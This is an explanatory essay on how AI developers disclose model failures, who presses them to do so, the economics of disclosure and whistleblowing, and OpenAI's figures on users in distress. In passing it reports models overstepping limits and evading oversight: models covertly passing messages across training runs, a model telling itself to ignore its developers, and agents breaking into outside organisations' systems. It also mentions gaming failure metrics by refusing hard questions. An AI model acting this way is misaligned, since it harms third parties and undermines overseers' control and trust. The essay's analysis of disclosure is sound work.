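# Pressure on AI developers to disclose model failures, and the part played by former employees

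## What developers know about their models' failures and who presses them to tell

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train and release the most capable AI models. These developers run the tests, store the conversations and receive the complaints, so they usually know more than outsiders about how often a model fails and whether a fix helped. Most of what the public learns about these failures comes from what developers publish. Researchers, governments, journalists and the companies' own current and former staff press them to publish more, and California and the European Union now require some disclosure by law.

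By at least one measure, large AI developers leave much undisclosed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor requested, cites a 2024 index that scored 14 large developers on how much they made public. They averaged 47% for the risks of their models, 31% for their measures against those risks, and 15% for what happened once people were using the models. The index counts disclosures, so a company could score well and still have models that fail often.

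### From training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's path into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Other developers follow roughly the same order.

During research, engineers train the model and test it in sandboxes, computing environments that they try to close off from the outside world. Many of the tests are evaluations, which score the model on a fixed set of tasks according to a fixed rule. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) adds two other sources of evidence, monitoring of what the model does during training and use, and adversarial audits, in which testers try to provoke the behaviour they fear. Failures already appear during research. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models had used one of its internal software stores as a message board, passing requests and answers between separate training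 exercises, as Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*.

Next the developer's own staff start to use the model, giving it work that no customer could. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists such work: doing research on the next model, generating its training data, running evaluations and maintaining the company's core systems. A model that misbehaves at this stage could plant flaws in its successor before anyone outside the company has heard of either model.

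OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company decides whether to release a model. The company runs evaluations to see whether the model may have reached a capability level it has defined in advance as dangerous. It then records why it judges the remaining risk acceptable, with recommendations from an internal Safety Advisory Group. If the risk is too high, the company must hold the model back until further safeguards reduce it. After release, the company expects to learn of failures from automated monitoring, employees, users' support tickets, regulators and the press. A response team looks for the root cause, scope and impact, and may write a retrospective.

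Developers accumulate four kinds of records about their models' failures, each with different uses. Test results can be used to calculate a failure rate, because the tester chose how many cases to run. Usage logs show what people really asked, but the wrong answers in them aren't marked, so someone has to grade a sample. Complaints are already marked as failures, but they leave out the failures nobody noticed. An incident review can explain a single event in depth without showing how common such events are.

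### Why outsiders cannot rebuild the records

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people ask a chatbot two million questions about medicine doses in a month. The developer draws 10,000 of them from its logs, pays pharmacists to grade the answers, and finds 150 wrong. That is a failure rate of 1.5%, or about 30,000 wrong answers. A researcher outside the company finds 40 complaints on social media but doesn't know how many questions people asked. Even with that total, the researcher would calculate a failure rate of only 0.002%, which is too low by a factor of 750, because most people who received a wrong answer never found out or never posted about it.

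The researcher can also write 500 dosing questions and put them to the chatbot directly. If 15 answers (3%) are wrong, nobody can tell without the logs whether the model is twice as bad as the developer believes or the researcher's questions are harder than the ones patients ask. The developer may also have changed the model or its hidden instructions since the complaints came in, in which case the test measures a different product.

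Developers know more about their models' failures than outsiders do, but they can still miss some. Somebody had to think of sampling the dosing questions. OpenAI did not know that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, until Hugging Face told it several weeks later, according to Wheatley (2026) in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*. Bommasani and colleagues argue more generally that developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of a technology that spreads this fast. So to meet a demand for disclosure, a company sometimes has to look for failures it doesn't yet know about.

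### System cards and safety frameworks

A system card accompanies a model's release and reports the model's tests, known failures and safeguards. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has sections on training, external testing and the release decision. Readers take much of the content on trust. Anthropic has since corrected its account of one test in the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one later model. The card had described a change in grading that Anthropic had not yet made when it ran the tests behind the published scores. Anthropic acknowledged the mistake, which a reader with only the card could hardly have caught.

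In a safety framework, a developer states in advance which risks it will test its models for and what it will do if a model crosses a danger threshold. Twelve companies had published one by the time of *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Most cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models acting on their own, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but they differ on where the thresholds lie, how often the company tests, and whether crossing a threshold means pausing development or deleting the model. The frameworks mostly don't cover ordinary errors, such as wrong doses.

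The rules do sometimes force developers to act. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's *Preparedness Framework*. That means the model, with the right tools, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The designation obliged OpenAI to add stronger safeguards.

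A written rule also gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to. Anthropic's framework requires it to publish a discussion of how the risks have changed when it releases a significantly more capable model. The online post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* used Anthropic's documents to argue that partner companies had the model well before 7 April 2026, and that the discussion did not appear when the rule required it. Such disputes depend largely on whether giving a model to a few partners, or to staff, counts as releasing it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that most of the definitions of "deploy" it examined could cover more than a public release.

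### Who presses, and what they can compel

Independent researchers cannot force developers to disclose anything. They can test any publicly available model, but Bommasani and colleagues point out that companies' terms of service often forbid safety research, which exposes testers to bans or lawsuits. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a guarantee against such reprisals.

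Outside evaluators, independent organisations such as METR that test models or company practices, can learn more because developers give them access. Until recently that mostly meant testing a model through an external interface before launch. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by the AI governance research institute GovAI, argues for giving evaluators access like an employee's to internal systems, staff and documents, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. In November OpenAI gave roughly this kind of access to four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for the scope of the work, disputes, talks with employees and publication. Such access can be very productive. Charnock and colleagues recount that a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's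 internal monitoring and security systems found several new vulnerabilities. But developers grant this access by choice and can decline to renew it.

Regulators can compel developers to disclose only what the statute allows. California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks for a description of how the developer has used each model. Charnock and colleagues read neither as specifying which facts about internal use the developer must hand over or make public. The rules can also fail to cover unforeseen events. After OpenAI confirmed an incident involving a German wiki, Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the EU code OpenAI had signed sets reporting deadlines, but none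 for an event of that type. Some state bodies do not try to compel disclosure at all. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute says it does not want to mandate requirements and offers its expertise instead. Legislators can change what regulators may demand, and committees of the US Congress can subpoena witnesses and documents themselves.

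Unlike researchers, someone who sues a developer in an American court can usually demand relevant internal documents and question employees under oath, provided the case survives early attempts to have it dismissed. The process is slow and covers only what bears on the claim, and a settlement or a judge's sealing order can keep the results from the public.

Journalists, like researchers, can ask a company for information and cannot force it to answer, but they bring an audience and give insiders somewhere to take what they know. Insiders, meaning current or former employees and contractors, may have seen the graded sample of dosing questions. They cannot order the company to publish it, and if they hand it over, they may lose their jobs or be taken to court.

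### Dissent, whistleblowing, leaks, resignations and later criticism

The law and an AI company's contracts treat different ways of speaking up about the company differently, though news reports tend to call anyone who does so a whistleblower. Some ways also reveal far more than others. An engineer, for example, might rerun a dosing test after the company has announced a repair and find the failure rate unchanged.

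| Act | What the engineer does | What marks it out |
|---|---|---|
| Internal dissent | Tells a manager that the next launch should wait | Stays inside the company; need not allege any wrongdoing |
| Whistleblowing | Reports to the board or a regulator that the company is misleading patients | Alleges wrongdoing or danger, to someone able to act on it |
| Leaking | Sends the test file to a reporter without permission | Passes on confidential material, whatever it concerns |
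| Public resignation | Quits and posts the reasons | Uses the departure itself as the message |
| Criticism after leaving | Calls the company careless in an interview a year later | Comes from someone with no current access |

One act can fall under several of these names. The leaked test file might also be whistleblowing if it exposes a danger and the press counts as someone able to act, whereas a leaked launch date would only be a leak. A public resignation draws attention but may reveal nothing new about the model. A former employee's criticism can be well informed but out of date, because the company may have since fixed the fault. The critic may also have signed a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company even with public facts. The 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which Bommasani and colleagues mention, fits none of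 the rows well. Current and former employees of AI companies signed it together to argue for the freedom to raise concerns in future, not to report a particular failure.

Companies have an interest in keeping concerns internal. Under the disclosure procedure that OpenAI announced in September 2026, any employee may flag suspected misbehaviour by a model, Fried and Sabin reported. An employee who argues for publication and is overruled can appeal to senior leadership, the last stage of appeal in their account.

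### The failure, the rate and the repair

People who call for "transparency" about failures may want any of three things, and a company can grant one while withholding the others.

The least demanding form of disclosure is to say that a failure happened. OpenAI did this in September 2026 when it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and six accompanying reports. In one, an unreleased model had written instructions into its own working summaries telling itself to ignore messages from its developers. Even this kind of disclosure can leave the timing unclear. OpenAI said it had observed the behaviour in the last six months, whereas Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to the previous October. Both can be true if the company noticed some of it late, but outsiders cannot check.

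Disclosing the failure rate is harder, because it requires defining failure and knowing how many outputs the model produced. Fried and Sabin reported 27 affected summaries in that case but not how many summaries the model had written. That number would be alarming out of a hundred summaries and much less so, though perhaps still worrying, out of ten million.

Showing that the fix worked is the most demanding step. In the dosing example, the developer would have to run the same test before and after the repair, on questions the repair team had never seen, and check that the chatbot had not started refusing every question about medicines. Ideally, someone else would run the test. The closest disclosure that Charnock and colleagues propose for models used by a company's own staff is an account of how the company stress-tested its safeguards, for instance by trying to make a model fool the systems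 that monitor it.

Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some of this information, since details of safeguards can help attackers bypass them and details of internal use can reveal a company's methods to rivals. Charnock and colleagues accept both points but say that a developer can publish a summary and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. That seems right for most cases. The objection is weakest against publishing a failure rate, because an attacker gains very little from knowing that 1.5% of doses are wrong but could gain a lot from working instructions for producing the failure.

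### What would count as a change

Whether pressure works depends on what one agrees to count. The useful test is whether the developer did something different before or after a launch, in a way that somebody outside could in principle confirm. On that test these changes in release practice count:

- **Delay.** The developer postpones a launch or halts work on a model. OpenAI reported that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.
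- **Restriction.** Fewer people get the model, or they get a weaker version. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work.
- **Withdrawal.** The developer takes a model or a feature away from people who already had it.
- **A new test or approval step.** Some check now stands between the model and its users, or its staff users, that was not there before.
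- **Regular publication.** Reports appear on a schedule, including when the news is bad.

Some of these changes are much easier to confirm than others. Anyone can see that a model is no longer available, but hardly anyone can verify a new approval step or OpenAI's statement, relayed by EconoTimes, that it now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools. A change can also be real without being caused by outside pressure. Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview because of the jump in the model's capabilities.

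Statements of concern and promises do not count as practices. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI describes safety cases as "an aspirational north star". Safety cases are structured arguments from evidence that a training run is safe enough to continue. They are a goal for now, and become a practice when a training run has to wait until its safety case is ready.

On 5 September 2026, Constantin reported that OpenAI had promised a disclosure framework within weeks. OpenAI published the framework on 16 September with six reports attached. It set itself deadlines of six business days for cases that are ready to disclose and twelve for those that need a minor investigation, with a longer process for complex ones. OpenAI has published reports once so far, and the practice will have become regular if later reports keep arriving within those limits.

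## Why publicity and insider warnings might change a company's conduct

Publishing a bad failure rate hurts a company, so anyone who expects pressure to work has to explain what the company would lose by keeping quiet. Customers who suspect the worst of a silent firm might leave, staff might quit, or an insider might report the company and get it penalized. Economists developed versions of these arguments for ordinary products and institutions, and the arguments apply only partly to AI developers.

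### Why a silent firm might have to speak

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller whose boxes hold up to 100 apples. The seller may leave a box unlabelled but may not lie about its contents. A sensible buyer assumes an unlabelled box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". By the same reasoning, "at least six" means exactly six, so the seller might as well print the true number. Grossman showed that this holds even for a monopolist.

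Three hypothetical AI developers, A, B and C, have chatbots that fail on 1%, 5% and 9% of questions. Customers would pay $100 for a chatbot that never failed and $5 less for each percentage point of failures. They know the three rates are equally common in the industry but not which developer has which.

1. While everyone is silent, customers assume the average, 5%, and pay $75.
2. A publishes its 1% and charges $95.
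3. The silent developers now average 7%, which is worth $65. B publishes its 5% and gets $75.
4. Only developers like C are still silent, so customers infer 9% and pay $55. C gains nothing by hiding.

Economists call this unraveling. Some step in it must fail for AI, because on the 2024 index described earlier, large developers averaged only 15% for disclosing what happened once people were using their models. If every step worked, nobody would need to press developers to disclose failures.

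The cost of publishing may explain a company's silence, but only if it is large. If publishing costs $12 per customer, B nets $63 by publishing. That is more than the $55 it would get by staying silent if customers took silence to mean 9%, but less than the $65 it would get if they took it to mean 7%, so B's choice depends on how suspicious its customers are. If publishing costs more than $20 per customer, B prefers silence in both cases. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) states that, in general, costs rule out full disclosure only if some firms would end up worse off by publishing than by letting buyers assume the worst.

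### Where the unraveling stops

Grossman's buyer can open the box and count the apples. If nobody can check a failure rate, C also announces 1%, customers stop believing any figure, and all three developers are back at $75. Grossman's example of an uncheckable claim is a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer specialist in the world, and a developer that calls a model its safest yet is making a similar claim. He suggested replacing such claims with a warranty against something the buyer can observe, such as a breakdown. A developer could promise to pay for wrong answers, although the customer would still have to notice them.

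Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied a salesman who can omit facts but cannot misstate them. The salesman discloses everything in this model because the buyer can tell when something is missing, an assumption Milgrom called extreme. Milgrom then supposed that the buyer can absorb only a few facts, which lets the salesman report just the most favourable ones. The buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one reported, but never learns how bad they are. A developer with forty test results and room for six in its launch announcement could likewise report the six most favourable.

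Developers often choose the tests, too. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) found that when sellers choose what information to generate, simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate. A certificate for "under 6%" would hide the difference between A and B, as would a bare statement that a model stayed below a danger threshold.

Unraveling also requires customers to know that the developer has a figure to hide. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that it breaks down when they don't. Suppose half the industry has never measured its failure rate. Of every six developers, three have no figure, and their true rates average 5%. The other three have measured. Those with rates of 1% and 5% publish, while C, at 9%, stays silent. The four silent developers average 6%, so customers pay them $70. Because customers can't tell C from a developer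 that never measured, C gets $15 more than the $55 it would get by publishing.

Some firms don't have the information they are asked to disclose. The vendors interviewed for *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) sell AI to governments and often build on another company's model. They said they could not disclose information they had no access to.

A law that requires companies to publish whatever they find can, by itself, make matters worse by discouraging testing. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. Without a mandate, customers suspect that a silent seller tested its product and disliked the result, but under a mandate they can believe that it never tested. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, likewise found that firms learn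 more about their products' risks when they may keep bad news to themselves. In their model, the difference disappears under strict liability, where a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The obvious remedy is to require testing as well as disclosure.

A regulator can sometimes do better by not watching every test, though. In Herresthal's model of hidden testing, the regulator has a higher safety standard than the company and is inclined to leave the product on sale. Private testing then benefits both if their standards are far apart, but harms the regulator if the standards are close.

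Finally, the pressure to disclose weakens if customers are not suspicious of silence. In a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people with private information disclosed the good and withheld the bad, and many recipients were not suspicious enough unless they got repeated feedback. If C's customers assume that a silent company is average, C keeps its $75. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) adds that disclosure becomes less likely as more customers are unaware that a harm is possible. Companies may therefore be less likely to disclose new kinds of AI failure, which fewer customers may know about.

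Users do respond to figures when they have them. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants could delegate decisions to an AI system they chose from a pool that included poor ones. Showing an accuracy score for each system improved their choices enough to offset a doubling of the number of bad systems. But the researchers supplied the scores, whereas a real developer decides whether to publish any. Participants who saw full information also remained wary, delegating only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time.

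Even perfectly informed customers care mainly about failures that hurt them. Someone buying a coding assistant has little reason to pay extra for one that is less likely to help a stranger attack a hospital. Market pressure is weakest for dangers like this, so the pressure has to come from regulators, investors or staff.

### Leaving or speaking up

*Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (Hirschman, 1970) describes two ways members can respond to an organisation in decline. They can leave, which is exit, or speak up to try to change it, which is voice. An engineer who quietly takes another job uses exit, one who argues against a launch uses voice, and one who resigns publicly uses both.

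When critics leave an organisation, fewer people may be left inside to press it to change. Lowenstein (2025) retells Hirschman's example of public schools that get worse. Affluent parents move their children to private schools, and the public schools lose some of their most influential critics. Something similar could happen at an AI company. Suppose four of the ten people who advise on launches want a delay, and three of them resign after the company overrules them. Only one objector is left to advise on the next launch, and the replacements may well be people who weren't bothered by the previous launch.

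The possibility that employees will resign can also give their objections more weight. Suppose a researcher wants a launch delayed, which would cost the company $3 million, and replacing her would cost $5 million. If managers are sure she will otherwise leave, granting the delay is cheaper. If they put the chance at half, refusing has an expected cost of only $2.5 million, so they launch on time. The threat therefore works for people who are hard to replace, have somewhere else to go and can convince managers that they mean it. It gives a junior contractor much less influence. It also works only before the resignation, because afterwards the company has already borne the cost.

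Hirschman at first assumed that exit (leaving) generally required no sacrifice, except where loyalty held people back, and that voice (speaking up) did. But an employee who would forfeit company shares by leaving does make a sacrifice. Hirschman later wrote that the protests of 1970, after the invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings, had reminded him that his reasoning about voice suited normal times. People sometimes speak out without seeing it as a sacrifice.

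Public resignations give outsiders a skewed view of how well internal pressure works, because they mostly reflect cases in which employees failed to change a company's conduct from within. If a company delays a launch because an employee threatened to leave, nobody announces the reason, whereas an employee whose threat fails may publish a resignation letter.

### What an insider stands to lose

Reporting a company to the authorities can leave an insider worse off financially. A hypothetical insider who has $2 million in equity and sees a 60% chance of losing it all to retaliation faces an expected loss of $1.2 million (0.6 × $2 million). If a whistleblower programme pays 30% of any penalty, the reward covers that loss only if the penalty is at least $4 million.

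In general, reporting pays for itself when

*q × r × F > p × L*

where *F* is the penalty, *r* the insider's share of it, *q* the chance that the report leads to a penalty, *p* the chance of retaliation and *L* the loss from it. The $4 million figure assumes that *q* is 1. If only one such report in four succeeds, the penalty has to reach $16 million. If anonymity cuts the chance of retaliation to 20%, the original threshold falls from $4 million to about $1.3 million. And if the company has broken no rule that carries a penalty, *F* is zero and no percentage will help.

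These inputs are plausible. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found retaliation in 57–67% of their cases, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the sanctions their tips bring about. Beri and Baker also report that the SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and made awards to 47 people. Most tips are unhelpful, so a well-documented report has much better odds than those figures suggest, but an insider would be rash to count on payment. The calculation also leaves out the effect on the rest of an insider's career in a small industry, and most people's unwillingness to risk most of their savings on an even-money bet.

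If money were the only motive, few insiders would report anything, yet some do. Beri and Baker found apparently moral motives in at least 87% of their cases, compared with 27% for financial motives. They drew the cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers, which leave out people who stayed silent or were ignored, and only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them. The gap therefore probably understates how much money matters, but conscience still has to be taken into account. An insider who would give up $1.2 million to see a danger exposed doesn't need a reward, but does need to believe that someone will act. Doubt that anyone would act was a deterrent in at least 40% of the cases. A well-staffed office that investigates tips may matter more to such a person than a bigger payout.

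Beri and Baker cite work by Anthony Heyes and Sandeep Kapur (2009) showing that the best policy depends on why people report. Someone acting on a grudge, a motive in at least a third of the cases, needs less encouragement, and an investigator would want to check their evidence carefully. Payment might weaken a sense of duty. Experiments on this have had mixed results, according to a review that Beri and Baker discuss, but rewards make people more likely to report overall.

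In Yehonatan Givati's 2016 model, as Beri and Baker summarise it, the best reward for a whistleblower rises with the company's gain from breaking the law and with what the whistleblower personally stands to lose. Both are probably high in AI. But the reward should not exceed the penalty. If a $4 million penalty earned a $5 million reward, the company and the insider could stage a violation and split the extra million. False reports also reduce the benefit of obeying the rules, but only if they succeed. Suppose a company that breaks the rules has a 50% chance of a $10 million fine, and one that obeys them has a 40% chance because investigators believe false tips. Obeying then saves only $1 million in expected fines.

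A penalty large enough to bring an insider forward may be far too small to change the company's behaviour. The insider breaks even at a penalty of $4 million, but a developer that expects to earn $50 million by launching before a repair would willingly pay that. If the chance of a penalty is one in four, the penalty has to exceed $200 million to make the early launch unprofitable.

### The case against disclosure

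Publicity can hurt the developer that looks hardest for failures. If two equally flawed models are tested, one 200 times and the other 20,000 times, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses will probably turn up in the second set of tests and almost certainly not in the first. The more diligent developer then has an alarming failure to disclose, while its rival's record looks clean. Publishing failure rates instead of raw counts doesn't solve this, because the less diligent developer would truthfully report a rate of zero for that failure. Readers need to know how much each company tested, and ideally a rule would set a minimum.

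Details of a failure can also help attackers or competitors, so Charnock and colleagues would let developers publish only a summary. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured a similar approach, and suggested some legal protection for companies that report early. But companies have reason to overstate the need for secrecy. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) accepts that secrecy can protect trade secrets and stop people gaming a system, but warns that a company may invoke these reasons strategically and so should not decide alone what to reveal. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed protecting whistleblowers to counter trade secrecy that shields algorithms from scrutiny.

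A subtler danger is that a warning can reveal a laboratory's progress. In Ding (2026), *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, a laboratory finds evidence of a dangerous capability and chooses whether to warn the public. The warning lets defenders patch their systems, but it also hints to a rival that the laboratory is ahead, and the rival may speed up. Laboratories with a valuable lead have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often. In Ding's numerical example, 18% of advanced laboratories with such evidence publish it, compared with 28% of the others, and the rival accelerates after 61% of warnings. Rewarding laboratories more for warning leads to more warnings but also more racing, and beyond some point the harm from the extra racing outweighs the benefit of the patches.

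Adding a confidential channel to defenders changes the example's results considerably. About 31% of advanced laboratories with evidence now report it, publicly or confidentially, and the rival accelerates after only 8% of public warnings. Ding chose the inputs for illustration, so these percentages show how the mechanism works but don't measure how real laboratories behave. The example is still a decent argument for letting developers warn defenders privately first. However, private reports do little to help customers compare products, so they can't replace published failure rates.

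Finally, companies may work on the published number and neglect everything else. In their review of earlier research, Erlei and colleagues describe restaurant hygiene grades that improved practices, and health-care report cards that affected providers' behaviour but also led them to select patients by risk. A chatbot developer could similarly have its chatbot refuse hard questions. If 9 of 100 answers are wrong and 5 of the errors fall among the 10 hardest questions, refusing those 10 leaves 4 errors in 90 answers. The failure rate drops from 9% to 4.4%, although the chatbot is no better at answering anything. Confidentiality would not solve this problem, but an outside tester who counts refusals and keeps some questions secret could detect it.

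### Predictions to test

Timing alone can't show which of these arguments is right, because a company may have planned a change before anyone demanded it. Ding recommends comparing a rival's response to a warning with the schedule the rival already had, and the same check makes sense for any change that follows a scandal or a resignation. Testing some of the predictions below, especially those about staff, also requires records that only the companies hold.

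| Argument | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Unraveling | Once outsiders can check the figures, more developers publish and silent ones lose customers | Silent developers keep their customers |
| Avoiding measurement | Rules that require publication but no testing lead to less testing | Testing holds steady or grows under such rules |
| Exit and voice | Staff who are hard to replace win more delays, and internal objections thin out after critics leave | Easily replaced staff win as often, and objections continue |
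| Expected cost | Better protection or larger rewards bring more well-founded reports | Such reports stay as rare as before |
| Warnings that spur rivals | Rivals bring work forward after public warnings, and a confidential channel brings in more reports | Rivals keep to their earlier schedules |
| Working on the number | Published scores improve while results on unpublished tests do not | Both improve together |

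## The failure rates and fixes that companies publish

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal planning in a given week. It also said an update had cut the model's bad responses to people in distress by 65–80%. That percentage is much more informative than a bare assurance that the model has become safer, but readers can't work out from it how often ChatGPT fails.

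### What a usable failure rate needs

Suppose again that a developer grades 10,000 answers about medicine doses and finds 150 wrong. To interpret that 1.5%, a reader needs to know what counts as a failure (whether a refusal does, for example, or a dose that is slightly too high), what the denominator is (answers, conversations or users), and what period the figure covers, which also shows which version of the model gave the answers. The reader also needs to know how the developer found the wrong answers, how many its method misses, and how many correct answers it flags. If the developer says it has fixed the fault, it has to repeat the same measurement after the fix.

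The choice of denominator can greatly change a failure rate. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, a rate of roughly one incident per 47,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, reports a fourth incident and a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, which gives a rate of about one in 120 million. The first rate is much closer to how often a model breaks into a system when it has the chance, because the wider search covered many kinds of training and testing records, and its first stage flagged only 9.2 million of them for possible internet access.

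The fourth incident also shows why the detection method matters. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which the company found in August while assembling material to share with METR. Without METR's request, the published count might still be three.

### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania, and around 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, a figure Raicu cites alongside these percentages in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, so the two shares come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week. Adding them would count some people twice,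 because some users show signs of both. Multiplying by 52 to get a yearly total would overcount even more, since the same person may be counted in several weeks.

The percentages describe how often users show signs of distress, whatever the cause, rather than how often ChatGPT fails. ChatGPT may have answered many of these users well. A failure rate would be the share of those conversations in which it answered badly. OpenAI did not publish that share for real use, but it published how much the share had fallen, along with results from two kinds of test.

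| Area | Weekly users showing signs | Fall in bad responses in real use | Failures on OpenAI's automated test, old GPT-5 and new | Fall in bad responses as clinicians judged them, GPT-4o to new GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 0.07% | 65% | 73%, then 8% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 65% | 23%, then 9% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | about 80% | 50%, then 3% | 42% |

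The columns use different baselines. For the real-use figures, OpenAI compared the updated GPT-5 with the version it had released on 15 August, whereas the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o, an older model. The suicide figures for users and messages also use different definitions. The figure for users covers explicit signs of planning or intent. OpenAI's figure for messages, 0.05%, also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan, so dividing one by the other would not show how many such messages a person in danger sends.

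A "bad response" here is one that does not fully comply with OpenAI's written guides to good behaviour. That could include anything from a slightly clumsy reply to one that encourages a delusion. A developer could show readers the difference by reporting the worst answers separately.

### How many failures a 65% reduction leaves

OpenAI's claim of a 65% reduction in bad answers doesn't show how many remain, because that depends on the original rate. If ChatGPT used to respond badly in 40% of conversations with people in distress, the reduction would leave 14,000 bad answers per 100,000 conversations. If the original rate was 2%, it would leave 700, a twentieth as many.

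OpenAI rightly warns against using the test results to fill the gap, because it chose the test conversations to be difficult. For instance, 8% of the 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania is about 45,000, but that isn't a sound estimate of failures a week. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* repeats that the error rates don't represent average use.

OpenAI's choice of conversations probably also makes the improvement look bigger than it was. According to the addendum, OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models were not yet handling ideally. For example, two models might each fail 10% of all questions, but not the same ones. If the second model is given 100 questions that the first one failed, it will fail about ten of them, so failures appear to drop from 100% to 10% although neither model is better. OpenAI's selection can't have been that strict, because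 the earlier GPT-5 passed between 27% and 77% of the tests, depending on the area. Some of the drop from 73% to 8% could still come from this effect. Testing both models on new conversations, chosen without looking at how either model did on them, would show how much.

The clinicians' results have a different baseline, but they are a useful check because people did the grading instead of software. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses and found 39–52% fewer bad ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. They agreed with one another 71–77% of the time, which is decent for judgements of this kind but means that competent clinicians would still disagree about many answers. A laboratory at MIT also found the new model significantly better in conversations that imitated mental health crises, according to the *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users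 Lost Touch With Reality*. The laboratory had worked with OpenAI on an earlier study. The update very likely did improve ChatGPT's answers, since all the evidence points the same way, but only OpenAI could say how many bad ones remained.

### What an imperfect detector does to a rare event

OpenAI can't have clinicians read every conversation, so it relies on automated detection, and for rare events even a very good detector can give a badly wrong total. Suppose that 0.1% of users really are in danger. The detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags just 0.1% of everyone else. Among a million users:

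- 1,000 are in danger, and the detector catches 900 of them.
- 999,000 are not, and the detector flags 999 of them anyway.
- The company therefore counts 1,899 people and reports 0.19%, nearly double the true rate.

More than half of the people flagged are false alarms. A reader who knew both error rates could undo the damage:

*true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)*

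If a detector catches 90% of affected users and wrongly flags 0.1% of unaffected users, a reported rate of 0.19% corresponds to a true rate of (0.19% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%), or 0.1%. This estimate depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If the detector wrongly flags 0.15% of unaffected users instead, the true rate is about 0.04%.

False alarms can also make an improvement or a deterioration look smaller than it is. Suppose the share of users in danger halves, to 0.05%. In every million users, the detector now catches 450 of the 500 in danger, but it still flags about 1,000 other people. The reported figure therefore falls by only about a quarter, from 0.19% to 0.145%.

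OpenAI acknowledges that its estimates may change materially. It compares its task to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. But it did not publish its detector's error rates alongside the estimates, so nobody outside the company can correct for them. The 0.07% could be too high or too low, so the figure of 560,000 people is best read as a rough indication of scale.

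### Adler's demand for proof

Steven Adler, a former safety lead at OpenAI, responded the next day with an essay that Raicu discusses. Adler wanted OpenAI to prove that it had dealt with the problems and to report on them repeatedly instead of once.

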